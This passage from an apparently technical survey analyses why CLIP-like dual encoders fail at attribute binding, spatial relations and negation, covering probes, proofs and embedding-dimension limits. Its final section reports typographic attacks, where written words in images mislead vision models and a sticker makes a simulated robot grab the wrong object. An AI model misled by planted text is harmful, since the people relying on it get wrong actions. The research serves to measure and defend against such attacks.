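$$s'(I,T) = u \cdot A v.$$

Training $A$ on images with their correct captions, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.95 on CLEVR test scenes and from 0.50 to 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the directions that the image and text probes used also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75 on CLEVR. The correction slightly reduced accuracy at classifying single objects.

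A version trained on everyday photographs raised accuracy on ARO's relation test from 0.63 to 0.82. That gain is harder to interpret because the training, like NegCLIP's, treated reordered captions as wrong, and much of NegCLIP's improvement on ARO verbs remained when the captions were paired with unrelated images. The synthetic results are better evidence of binding, since "red cube and blue sphere" is no more plausible than "blue cube and red sphere".

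Uselis and colleagues explain why the probes succeed. A scene's vector is roughly the sum of one vector per object, and these sums account for 75 to 84 percent of the variance in CLIP's image vectors on PUG:SPARE. Suppose that each object's vector is in turn the sum of its colour, its shape and a remainder $r$ specific to the combination:

$$u_{\text{red cube}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}}.$$

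Swapping the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere leaves the colour and shape terms of the scene unchanged. The two scenes differ only by

$$r_{\text{red cube}} + r_{\text{blue sphere}} - r_{\text{blue cube}} - r_{\text{red sphere}}.$$

A probe works if this difference is large enough to detect. CLIP's similarity score also requires the text encoder's remainders to line up with the image encoder's for every combination. That would be easiest if the remainders followed a simple rule that both encoders could learn, so Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from the names of the colours and shapes. For combinations the networks had not seen, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes but identified the right objects at most 20 percent of the time.

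Dual encoders can learn such a rule. When the researchers trained their own on synthetic scenes, the models matched unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered enough of the others. With 400 possible objects, about half of the others was enough. CLIP's remainders seem closer to a separate entry for each combination, so a linear correction may work less well on new combinations. Koishigarina and colleagues say they did not design their test of the correction to measure this.

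### Splitting a vector with a mirror

Left and right allow a cleaner analysis, because mirroring a photograph exchanges them and changes little else. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied ten dual encoders, including several versions of CLIP and SigLIP 2. Let $z(I)$ be the pooled vector of a photograph and $z(FI)$ the vector of its mirror image. They split $z(I)$ into

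$$z^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big), \qquad z^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big).$$

The two parts add up to $z(I)$. Mirroring the photograph leaves $z^{+}$ the same and reverses the sign of $z^{-}$, so they correspond to $a$ and $\delta e$ in the earlier analysis of a wrong caption choice. For any direction $w$,

$$w \cdot z(I) - w \cdot z(FI) = 2\, w \cdot z^{-}(I).$$

A linear probe can therefore distinguish a photograph from its mirror image only by using $z^{-}$. A probe that uses $z^{+}$ alone gives the same answer for both images, so it is right exactly half the time.

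The reversing part has a length of about 0.05 when the whole vector has length one. It therefore makes up about $0.05^2$, or 0.25 percent, of the squared length, and the photograph and its mirror image have a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used probes to detect whether a small object was to the left or right of a chair, an armchair or a table in 206 paired photographs from What's Up. Probes on the whole vector were correct 65 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the encoder. Probes on $z^{-}$ were more accurate for all ten encoders, at 77 to 99 percent, probably because removing $z^{+}$ discards much irrelevant variation.

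The encoders' own similarity scores did not distinguish left from right. Given a caption and the two photographs of a pair, the ten encoders ranked the correct photograph higher 50.2 percent of the time on average. The researchers also had the encoders rank each photograph against its mirror image. One SigLIP 2 model was right only 35.0 percent of the time, but it chose the mirrored photographs just as often with the opposite caption, which indicates a preference for those photographs rather than a reversal of left and right. After correction for such preferences, all ten encoders scored between 0.471 and 0.510, and none differed reliably from chance.

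### Why captions miss the signal

To check whether the captions were just badly worded, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried 22 pairs of ordinary phrasings. The best pair for each encoder scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on held-out photographs. They then searched a million captions per encoder, choosing the best pair of captions on half of the object pairs and testing it on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with median accuracies between 0.490 and 0.558.

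The search did succeed for ConvNeXt-CLIP, with a median accuracy of 0.678 over 20 repetitions. A user would be unlikely to type the winning caption, which began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side".

They also checked whether the text encoder's earlier layers represent left and right better than its last layer. Sammani and colleagues had found that negation is easiest to decode in the middle layers of CLIP's text encoder. For left and right, earlier layers did not help. Accuracy stayed between 0.476 and 0.534 at every layer of the eight encoders that passed a check of the method.

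A formula in the paper predicts accuracy from the geometry of the vectors. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average vector of the "left" photographs and that of the "right" photographs. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two captions' vectors, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix describing how photographs with the same answer vary. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, then

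$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^{2} = \delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. When $\delta$ has length one, the fraction equals $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert\cos\theta/(2\sigma)$. Here $\theta$ is the angle between the caption difference and the image difference, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the photographs along the caption difference.

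For ConvNeXt-CLIP, an ordinary phrasing has $\cos\theta = 0.023$ and a predicted accuracy of 0.515. Since $\Phi(0.038) \approx 0.515$, the factor $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert/(2\sigma)$ is about 1.6. The caption difference from the search has $\cos\theta = 0.128$, which would give $\Phi(0.21)$, or about 0.58, if the spread were the same. The photographs also vary about 30 percent less along that direction, which raises the prediction to 0.615. The observed accuracy was 0.635. With the original spread, perfect alignment would give about 0.95, so a caption that pointed in the right direction would be enough to read the side.

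Across the ten encoders, the formula's predictions for left and right were off by 0.016 on average. That was an easy test, because nearly all the observed values were close to 0.5. The formula also did well on a harder test, which used photographs of objects on or under others. Accuracy there ranged from 0.505 to 0.728, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results.

### Where pooling loses the relation

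The probes on What's Up may have detected the position of one object in the frame rather than a relation between two objects. In an appendix, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou report that the chair or table stays in the centre of the frame and only the smaller object moves. Knowing which half of the frame the smaller object is in gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs they could check. A vector that encodes "cup in the left half" would therefore pass the test even if "cup left of plate" were entangled with it or missing.

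To remove this shortcut, they pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in quarter turns, keeping each object upright. The "left" and "right" versions then differ only in that the two objects have swapped positions. They made 300 sets of four images.

A linear probe on the pooled vector could tell a horizontal arrangement from a vertical one at least 99.8 percent of the time. It identified which object was on the left with an accuracy of only 46.3 to 58.7 percent. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier did little better. Only one of 80 combinations of encoder, classifier and input exceeded 60 percent, reaching 61.3 percent. Its encoder, an older CLIP model called RN50, also reached 62.8 percent with a linear probe on some of the images. The nonlinear classifiers could find an artificial signal of similar strength that the researchers planted in the vectors,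 so a lack of data does not explain the failure.

Before pooling, the features of individual patches still contained the arrangement. A fixed rule using these features chose correctly among left, right, above and below 81 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

The results were similar on cluttered everyday photographs from VSR, a benchmark of spatial relations, where probes on the pooled vector scored between 0.475 and 0.527. On 635 items with common pairs of objects, the patch rule scored between 0.72 and 0.75, while pooled probes stayed between 0.48 and 0.54. The "unread" diagnosis therefore fits the position of one object in a clean photograph, but the pooled vector seems to lose the relation between two objects, in which case neither a better caption nor a matrix like $A$ can restore it.

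Pooling can weaken a relation in the text vector too. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed one spatial word in captions of up to five sentences, such as "on" to "beneath". They trained a probe to name the relation in the unedited captions, then measured how often it named the new relation in the edited ones. The probe scored 7 percentage points above chance on CLIP's pooled text vector, 37 on a count of the words in the caption, and 93, close to the maximum, on the features of the relation word itself. For colour words, the pooled vector did almost as well as the word counts. Part of the loss for relations came from squeezing several sentences into one vector. When the caption was only the edited sentence, the probe scored about half as far above chance on the pooled vector as on the word counts.

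Garg and Shani also tested whether a probe could tell captions such as "cat on mat" from versions with the nouns swapped, and it was right 57.4 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence that CLIP's text vector lacks word order than it may seem, because the test depends partly on whether the vector reflects plausibility. If both orders were equally plausible, even a vector that recorded the order perfectly would not show which caption was the original.

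### Whether training can teach left and right

Contrastive training can produce a pooled vector that records which object is on the left, in a very simple setting. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) used rows of ten pixels as images. Each object filled one pixel, whose value gave the object's category, and captions had the form "17 is on the left of 19". Five categories never appeared in the two-object training images. When trained on enough other categories, small dual encoders matched pairs of these held-out objects to the correct captions. Adding training categories helped much more than showing each pair in more arrangements.

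The researchers traced the ability to the image encoder's attention, which decides how much each pixel contributes to the pooled vector. One part of the encoder gave more weight to whichever object was further right. Suppose the right-hand object gets weight 0.7 and the left-hand one 0.3, and the two objects contribute $v_{17}$ and $v_{19}$. The two arrangements then give

$$0.3\,v_{17} + 0.7\,v_{19} \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7\,v_{17} + 0.3\,v_{19}.$$

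If the weights were equal, the sums would be identical. Yamamoto and colleagues removed the part of the attention that produced this left-to-right slope. The model still recognised which objects were present, but its accuracy at telling the two arrangements apart fell to nearly 50 percent.

Results were different for natural photographs. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated images and varied the share of captions that stated a true spatial relation from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy on left and right stayed at about 50 percent regardless of that share. When they put each photograph's mirror image in the same batch, with the caption reversed, accuracy was between 47.1 and 52.9 percent.

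The results probably differ because the synthetic task depends more on the relation. Two-object captions for the synthetic images differ only in the objects and their order, so the model has to learn the order to get a low loss. In a batch of natural photographs, the mirrored version is one of 1,023 wrong answers, and the model can reject nearly all the others based on the objects they contain. The synthetic study shows that dual encoders can learn left and right, but it does not suggest that they will do so from ordinary web captions.

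### Computing the relation from patches

Two papers from late 2026 avoid retraining by computing the relation from patch features. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou give each patch a horizontal coordinate $x_j$ from $-1$ at the left edge to $1$ at the right, and write $p_j$ for its feature vector. Up to a scaling factor, they store

$$X_I = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j\, p_j$$

for each image. For the query "A left of B", the score is $X_I \cdot (t(B) - t(A))$, where $t$ gives the text vector of an object's name. They add this score, suitably weighted, to the ordinary similarity.

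Suppose an image has four patches in a row, with coordinates $-0.75$, $-0.25$, $0.25$ and $0.75$. The first patch has similarity 0.3 to "cup", the last has similarity 0.3 to "plate", and all other similarities are 0.2. The stored vector's inner product with "cup" is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(-0.75\times 0.3 - 0.25\times 0.2 + 0.25\times 0.2 + 0.75\times 0.2\big) \approx -0.019,$$

and with "plate" it is about $+0.019$. "Cup left of plate" therefore scores about $+0.038$ and "plate left of cup" about $-0.038$. The method learns no parameters, and it needs only one extra stored vector for left and right and another for above and below.

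Using 118,287 photographs, the researchers compared images that matched a left/right query with images of the same kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The ordinary score ranked the matching image higher 51 to 53 percent of the time, and the combined score 81 to 96 percent. When each matching image was ranked against 20 reversed ones, the combined score put it first 37 to 75 percent of the time, and the ordinary score about 5 percent, the same as guessing.

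Li and colleagues compare the centres of the image patches that match each noun. With this method, CLIP reaches 90 percent accuracy on ARO's left/right pairs, and the result also holds on several other tests. The table compares the models' ordinary scores with their scores under this method.

| Test | Guessing (%) | CLIP score (%) | CLIP patches (%) | SigLIP 2 score (%) | SigLIP 2 patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
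| ARO left/right | 50 | 49.6 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 92.1 |
| COCO-spatial | 50 | 45.3 | 92.3 | 49.0 | 96.5 |
| What's Up, set B | 50 | 53.7 | 93.2 | 51.7 | 100.0 |
| VSR, horizontal | 50 | 53.9 | 73.9 | 54.7 | 76.1 |
| What's Up, set A | 25 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 29.2 | 74.3 |

With unrelated images, the patch method fell to about chance on all five tests, so its gains depend on having the matching image. The method fails when it cannot locate an object, which happened less often with SigLIP 2 than with CLIP on What's Up set A. Some other errors, on VSR, occurred because the annotators sometimes meant a chair's own left, while the method always uses the viewer's left.

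Li and colleagues conclude that the frozen encoder retains the direction. A more cautious description is that the encoder retains where the objects are, and the method supplies the concept of "left" through the patch coordinates. A cruder method in the same paper, which compares separately encoded regions of the image, supports this reading. It scored 83.7 percent on ARO's left/right pairs with CLIP, even though the encoder only has to recognise the objects in each region and the rule supplies the direction.

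### What a new scorer has to be told

All these repairs require someone to say in advance what to look for. A probe needs images labelled for the relation, and the matrix $A$ needs captions with the relevant words swapped. Both patch methods need a query already divided into two objects and a direction. When Mostajabdaveh and Zhou replaced ready-made queries with free-form sentences and a simple parser, the parser extracted a usable left/right query from only 37 percent of them, and average accuracy fell from 87.4 to 62.8 percent.

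Applying a spatial scorer to every caption can also lower retrieval accuracy. On a standard retrieval test, the parser found a relation in 6.5 percent of the captions. For those captions, the ordinary score ranked the right photograph first 29 to 53 percent of the time, depending on the encoder, while the combined score did so only 19 to 30 percent of the time.

In the example of the cup and the plate, a patch method could rank "cup left of plate" above "kitchen" if the phrase were on the candidate list. It could not identify the relation from a list that contained only "cup", "plate" and "kitchen". A designer could add the relations automatically. Twenty kinds of object form 190 pairs, so testing each pair for left/right and above/below would take 380 candidates, which takes little compute with stored vectors. The list would still cover only the relations the designer had thought of, and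 labels that depended on who was holding the cup would need another scorer.

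## Proofs about what a single similarity score can express

Caption tests and probes measure existing models. A proof can show that a certain kind of score cannot do something, however the model is trained, provided the model meets the proof's assumptions. Some proofs about dual encoders show limits on what the vectors can contain. Others show limits only on the rule that compares the vectors, so a different scorer could still succeed.

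### The conditions for an ideal CLIP

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks whether any arrangement of unit-length image and text vectors could meet a list of requirements, regardless of how a network might learn it. Let $i$ be an image's vector and $t$ a text's vector. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be kinds of object, $a$ and $b$ attributes, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ spatial relations. The table gives the main requirements.

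| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Content | An image matches the name of an object it shows better than the name of one it does not show | $i(x,y)\cdot t(x) > i(x,y)\cdot t(z)$ |
| Binding | Swapping the attributes of two objects changes the image's vector | $i(x_a,y_b)\cdot i(x_b,y_a) < 1$ |
| Space | Images that share a relation are more alike than images that do not | $i(x,g_1,y)\cdot i(x,g_1,z) > i(x,g_1,y)\cdot i(x,g_2,z)$ |
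| Negation | No text is less similar to "not $x$" than "$x$" is | $t(x)\cdot t(\neg x) < t(y)\cdot t(\neg x)$ |
| Negation | Two negated texts are more alike than the same texts without the negation | $t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y) > t(x)\cdot t(y)$ |

The content condition also requires two images of the same object with different attributes to be more alike than images of different objects. The paper's abstract states that no space can meet any two of the four conditions at once, but its proofs cover only pairs that include the content condition.

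### Why swapped colours collapse

The binding proof begins with the vector for an image of two objects. Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector $u$ that is as similar as possible to the two objects' own vectors and as dissimilar as possible to those of all other objects. It maximises

$$u\cdot\Big(i(x^1)+i(x^2)-\sum_{j\ge 3} i(x^j)\Big).$$

They assume that the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero. The subtracted sum then equals $-(i(x^1)+i(x^2))$, so the best vector $u$ for an image of two objects points along $i(x^1)+i(x^2)$, making it a rescaled sum of the two single-object vectors.

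Next they add attributes. A red cube has to stay close to "cube" and move towards "red", which suggests

$$i(\text{red cube}) = (1-\delta)\,i(\text{cube}) + p\,t(\text{red}).$$

If cubes and spheres are equally similar to "red", the weight $p$ is the same for both.

A small example shows the consequence. Let the four coordinates stand for cube, sphere, red and blue, and take $\delta = 0.2$. A length of one then requires $p = 0.6$, and the vectors are

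$$\text{red cube} = (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), \qquad \text{blue sphere} = (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6),$$
$$\text{blue cube} = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), \qquad \text{red sphere} = (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0).$$

The first two add up to $(0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6)$, and so do the last two. After rescaling, both scenes have the same vector, $(0.57, 0.57, 0.42, 0.42)$, which violates the binding condition.

Linear probes on CLIP's image vectors recovered the right colour for each object almost every time. The vectors therefore do not have the form given in the proof, which would leave out binding and make every probe for it fail.

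The gap is in the first step. The content condition is an inequality, but the proof replaces it with a maximum. Suppose that a fifth coordinate records the pairing, with 0.2 for "red cube, blue sphere" and $-0.2$ for the swapped scene. The two vectors become

$$\frac{(0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2)}{1.43} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{(0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, -0.2)}{1.43}.$$

The vectors for the two scenes have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the binding condition holds. The content condition also holds, because each scene has a similarity of 0.56 to "cube" and to "sphere" and 0 to an object on a separate axis. If the captions have the same vectors as the scenes they describe, the right caption scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0.96. The fifth coordinate corresponds to the remainder that Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found in CLIP's vectors for particular combinations of colour and shape.

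Kang and colleagues simulated departures from the exact sum by adding random noise to the vectors, and the cosine between the two scenes stayed close to 1. However, a trained encoder's departures from the sum would not be random, and two vectors with a cosine close to 1 can still be distinguished. In the probing studies, a photograph and its mirror image had a cosine of about 0.995, and probes could often tell them apart.

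The assumption that the object vectors cancel is also doubtful. The paper justifies it by the symmetry of random vectors in many dimensions, but 1,000 random unit vectors typically add up to a vector of length about 32. Without this assumption, the two scenes would still be indistinguishable, because the extra term is the same for both. The proof does establish that a purely additive code cannot represent binding.

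The paper concludes from the proof that neither fine-tuning CLIP nor re-projecting its vectors can repair it. The learned matrix $A$ is a counterexample for binding, since it re-projects the text vectors and lets the score distinguish most swapped colours on rendered shapes. The paper's own experiments test spatial relations. On What's Up, where guessing gets 25 percent, CLIP fine-tuned on synthetic scenes got 25.5, and a small network that scored pairs of pooled vectors got 25.4. A network that instead received the similarity of every word to every image patch got 62.6. The comparison supports using patches, but it is weak evidence that the pooled vectors lack spatial information, because probes trained on What's Up photographs could read the smaller object's position from those vectors.

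### Spatial relations and negation

The other two proofs also turn inequalities into maxima. The one about space can be illustrated with three images of a cup and a plate. In the first, both objects are in the left half of the frame, with the cup left of the plate. In the second, both are still in the left half, but the cup is right of the plate. In the third, the cup is left of the plate, but both are in the right half. The first image should resemble both the second and the third more than it resembles an image that shares neither its location nor its order.

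Kang and colleagues split each image's vector into a part common to all images of these two objects and a small part $e$ for the layout. They choose $e$ to be as similar as possible to the true captions and as dissimilar as possible to the false ones. The captions true of the second image are false of the third and vice versa, so $e_3 = -e_2$. Therefore $e_1\cdot e_2 = -\,e_1\cdot e_3$, so the two dot products cannot both be positive.

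However, the second and third images don't have to be exact opposites to meet the requirements. With $e_2 = (1,0)$, $e_3 = (0,1)$ and $e_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$, both products are 0.71. If the first coordinate stands for location and the second for order, each image also matches its true captions better than its false ones.

In the negation proof, the maximum puts "not $x$" exactly opposite $x$. Two minus signs cancel, so

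$$t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y) = (-t(x))\cdot(-t(y)) = t(x)\cdot t(y),$$

and the negated texts cannot be more alike than the originals. One of the negation conditions is questionable to begin with. It requires "dog" to be less similar to "no dog" than "toaster" is, although "dog" and "no dog" share a subject. An image search needs only the photographs with dogs to score low for "no dog".

Even this strong condition is compatible with the others if negated texts share a component along a separate direction. Let "dog" be $(1,0,0)$ and "cat" $(0,1,0)$, and let "no dog" be $(-0.71, 0, 0.71)$ and "no cat" $(0, -0.71, 0.71)$. Then "no dog" has a similarity of $-0.71$ to "dog", 0 to "cat", and 0.5 to "no cat". If photographs also have a modest component along the third axis, so that a photograph of a cat is $(0, 0.89, 0.45)$, that photograph is more similar to "no dog" than to "dog". Sammani and colleagues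 improved CLIP's search results in a similar way, by pushing negated queries along a learned direction.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) builds on this framework and argues that any proof of failure must be conditional, so its value depends on how natural and how checkable its condition is. The paper's own condition is that two captions with swapped attributes both lie close to a neutral text that mentions the same things without pairing them. If "close" means a cosine of at least $1-\delta$, each caption is within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of the neutral text, and the captions are within $2\sqrt{2\delta}$ of each other. Their similarity scores with any image can then differ by at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$.

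This bound is loose for CLIP. Li and colleagues measured a median distance of 0.225 between CLIP's swapped captions, so the bound allows their scores to differ by up to 0.225. At CLIP's maximum temperature setting, a gap one tenth that size would give the right caption more than nine times the weight of the wrong one. The captions are therefore far enough apart for CLIP to succeed.

### Logical connectives

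Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, had earlier proved that CLIP-like models cannot respect "and", "or" and "not" together. The proof requires a caption's embedding to have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with the embedding of every image the caption is true of, and exactly $-1$ with that of every image it is false of. "A cat or a dog" is true of both a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, so the embeddings of both photographs must point in the same direction as the caption's. "A cat" is true of the first photograph, so its embedding must point in that direction too. But "a cat" is false of the second photograph, so its embedding must also point in the opposite direction, which is impossible.

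No one would expect a cosine of exactly 1 from a trained model, and Brody leaves open what happens when the requirement is looser. The argument still holds if true descriptions must lie within a small enough angle $\theta$ of the image, and false ones within $\theta$ of the opposite direction. The cat photograph is then within $\theta$ of both "a cat" and "a cat or a dog", and the dog photograph is also within $\theta$ of "a cat or a dog", so "a cat" is at most $3\theta$ from the dog photograph. But "a cat" is false of the dog photograph, so it must also be at least $180^\circ-\theta$ away. Both conditions cannot be met if $\theta$ is below $45^\circ$, which corresponds to cosines above 0.71. Matching pairs in CLIP usually have cosines nearer 0.3, so the result does not apply to them.

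Brody suggests using CLIP only for basic categories and combining its scores outside the model. This is a practical way to handle negation in a candidate list. If "logos" has an AUROC of 0.1 for a label, reversing the ranking gives 0.9 for "no logos" without requiring the text encoder to represent "no".

### Scores that tie whatever the training

Li and colleagues prove that certain scores cannot distinguish a caption from the version with its nouns swapped. Their first theorem covers any score that depends only on the image and on how many times each word occurs, where the text encoder turns each word into a vector separately. One example is a score that finds the best-matching image patch for each word and adds up the similarities. "Cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup" contain the same words, so they get the same score for any given image. The proof holds for any values of the word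 and patch vectors, so no training can make the two scores differ.

A designer might try to fix this by adding relations. Let $R_{jk}$ describe how the part of the image matched to word $j$ relates to the part matched to word $k$, and let $B$ record how the caption relates the words. The relational score is

$$\sum_{j,k} R_{jk}\,B_{kj},$$

and reversing the caption's relation replaces $B_{kj}$ with $B_{jk}$. If $R$ is symmetric, meaning that $R_{jk}=R_{kj}$, the sum stays the same. This is the second theorem. The distance between patches is symmetric, and so is the similarity of their features. If the cup and the plate are three patches apart, each is three patches from the other, and both captions get the same score. Horizontal displacement does distinguish them, because it is 3 in one direction and $-3$ in the other.

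A third theorem covers real captions, where swapping the nouns also changes which word is matched to which patches. The swap only reorders the matches, so a symmetric score still ties, provided the rest of the sentence keeps its structure. Counting each tie as half right gives an accuracy of exactly 50 percent.

These theorems imply that a new scorer meant to improve on CLIP by matching words to image patches will still fail to distinguish left from right if it uses only similarities and distances. They do not explain why CLIP's ordinary score fails, because CLIP's text encoder processes the whole caption and gives swapped captions different vectors.

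They also limit only the score, since the patches in the example still show where the cup and the plate are. The collapse in the binding proof, by contrast, would limit the information itself.

### How many sets of images a vector can pick out

Another group of proofs starts from the number of coordinates in a vector. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied text search, where a query vector should rank the relevant documents above all others. Their theorem applies equally to images ranked against a phrase. Suppose that for every set of $k$ items out of $n$ there is a query that scores each item in the set at least $2\gamma$ above every item outside it. Then the number of dimensions $d$ satisfies

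$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}.$$

The proof compares the queries $u_S$ and $u_T$ for two different sets. Some item $v_i$ belongs only to the first set and some item $v_j$ only to the second. The score of $v_i$ is at least $2\gamma$ higher than that of $v_j$ under the first query and at least $2\gamma$ lower under the second, so $(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$. Since $v_i$ and $v_j$ are unit vectors, they are at most 2 apart, so the queries are at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius $1+\gamma$. Comparing volumes gives the bound.

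With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a million items, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, report more favourable results. If any positive margin will do, $2k+1$ dimensions are enough however many items there are, although the margin may be minute. The best margin possible in any number of dimensions is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, which shrinks as the sets get larger. Coming close to it requires a dimension of the order of $k\log(n/k)$, which is also sufficient and grows only slowly with the size of the collection. For sets of 100, the best margin is about 0.05, so the figures of 425 and 3,296 were calculated for a margin that no number of dimensions could provide.

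A candidate list also needs much less than the ability to retrieve every possible set. Most sets of 100 photographs share nothing that a person would name. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem cannot predict which kinds of set will fail.

To test real models, they built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short texts listing what people like, with 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 texts. Embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the right answers among their top 100. But when the researchers optimised the vectors directly for the 46 texts, 12 dimensions were enough. The models they tested had at least 1,024, so having too few dimensions cannot be the main cause of their poor results.

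Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, looked for the cause by keeping the document vectors fixed and using the right answers to compute a good vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved at least 95 percent of the right documents, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50 percent. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, a model with 4 billion parameters found all the right answers to its training queries but only 6.8 percent of those to new queries. Computing the good vectors requires knowing the answers, so the result shows only that suitable query vectors exist. The document vectors contain the information needed to retrieve the right sets, but the trained encoders often fail to use it, much as the position of a single object is present in CLIP's image vectors but goes unused.

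Storing several vectors per item can help. A fine-tuned model that stores one vector for each word retrieved 99.8 percent of the right answers to the new LIMIT queries. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that Weller and colleagues had suggested such models without proving an advantage. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves an advantage for a specially constructed family of ranking tasks, where a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with the size of the task.

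### Opposites on a candidate list

Suppose a person labels photographs "yes" when the cup is left of the plate, and the candidate list contains both "cup left of plate" and "plate left of cup". A scorer that distinguished the two relations would give the first phrase an AUROC near 1 and the second an AUROC near 0. A scorer covered by the tie theorems gives both phrases the same score on every photograph, so their AUROCs are equal, and adding the correct phrase to the list is no more useful than adding its opposite. Labeling more photographs only makes the estimate of their shared AUROC more precise.

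The shared value can still be high. If the "yes" photographs show more kitchens and the words "cup" and "plate" match kitchens well, both phrases might get 0.7. A user who saw only "cup left of plate" near the top of the list could take this as evidence that the cup's position matters. Scoring each relational candidate together with its opposite helps prevent this mistake and needs only one more text vector per candidate. If both phrases score well above 0.5, the scorer is responding to something other than the relation.

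Ordinary CLIP scores do not tie exactly, so one of the two phrases will score slightly higher, but for left and right the higher score is almost no evidence of where the cup is. Combining scores outside the model, as Brody suggests for logical connectives, does not help here because "cup left of plate" is not a logical combination of "cup" and "plate". The scorer needs some access to where the objects are.

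## Experiments that add misleading text or context to images

The clearest way to find out whether two concepts are entangled is to change only one of them in an image and see whether the score for the other changes. Most of these experiments use images with words in them, because words are easy to add to a photograph and to cover up.

### Words that override objects

Goh (2021) showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a handwritten label can make CLIP misidentify an object. In the best-known example, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because of a note that read "iPod". The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* also describes a dog that CLIP took for a pizza because the word "pizza" was in the picture, and a poodle that it took for a piggy bank because of several dollar signs. The dollar signs activated a unit in the network that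 responds to many representations of money, including pictures of piggy banks. Units like this respond to an idea in both pictures and writing, which helps CLIP match images to captions but also makes it harder for CLIP to distinguish a thing from its written name.

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect on a large scale by photographing objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Their 1,162 images cover 660 objects and 206 words or phrases. They also made two copies of each image, one with the writing covered in the note's colour and one with the same word typed onto the note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. All three versions include the note, so any difference in accuracy comes from the writing.

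Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with the handwritten word and 36 points with the typed one. The table shows two of these models and four multimodal language models.

| Model | Writing covered (%) | Handwritten word (%) | Typed word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14-336 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 | 75.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
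| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI's CLIP scored 33.9 percent, so it chose the handwritten word about twice as often as the object.

Among the CLIP-type models, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. Models with the same architecture scored between 68 and 92 percent on the handwritten words, depending on their training set. One trained on an unfiltered collection of image-text pairs scored 88.7 percent. Another, trained only on the pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches, scored 71.2 percent. The filter may have favoured pictures with their captions printed in them.

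Both LLaVA models in the table use the OpenAI encoder in the first row. The larger model still chose the object 84.9 percent of the time, so the encoder's features must contain enough information to tell the object from the word. LLaVA can use the features of individual patches, whereas CLIP's score uses only the pooled embedding.

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested how misleading text affects a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. The robot's standard software doesn't use CLIP, so they added CLIP to decide which detected object is the goal. They then placed a sticker showing the goal's name on the robot's route. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes, and in 37 of those it picked up the sticker.

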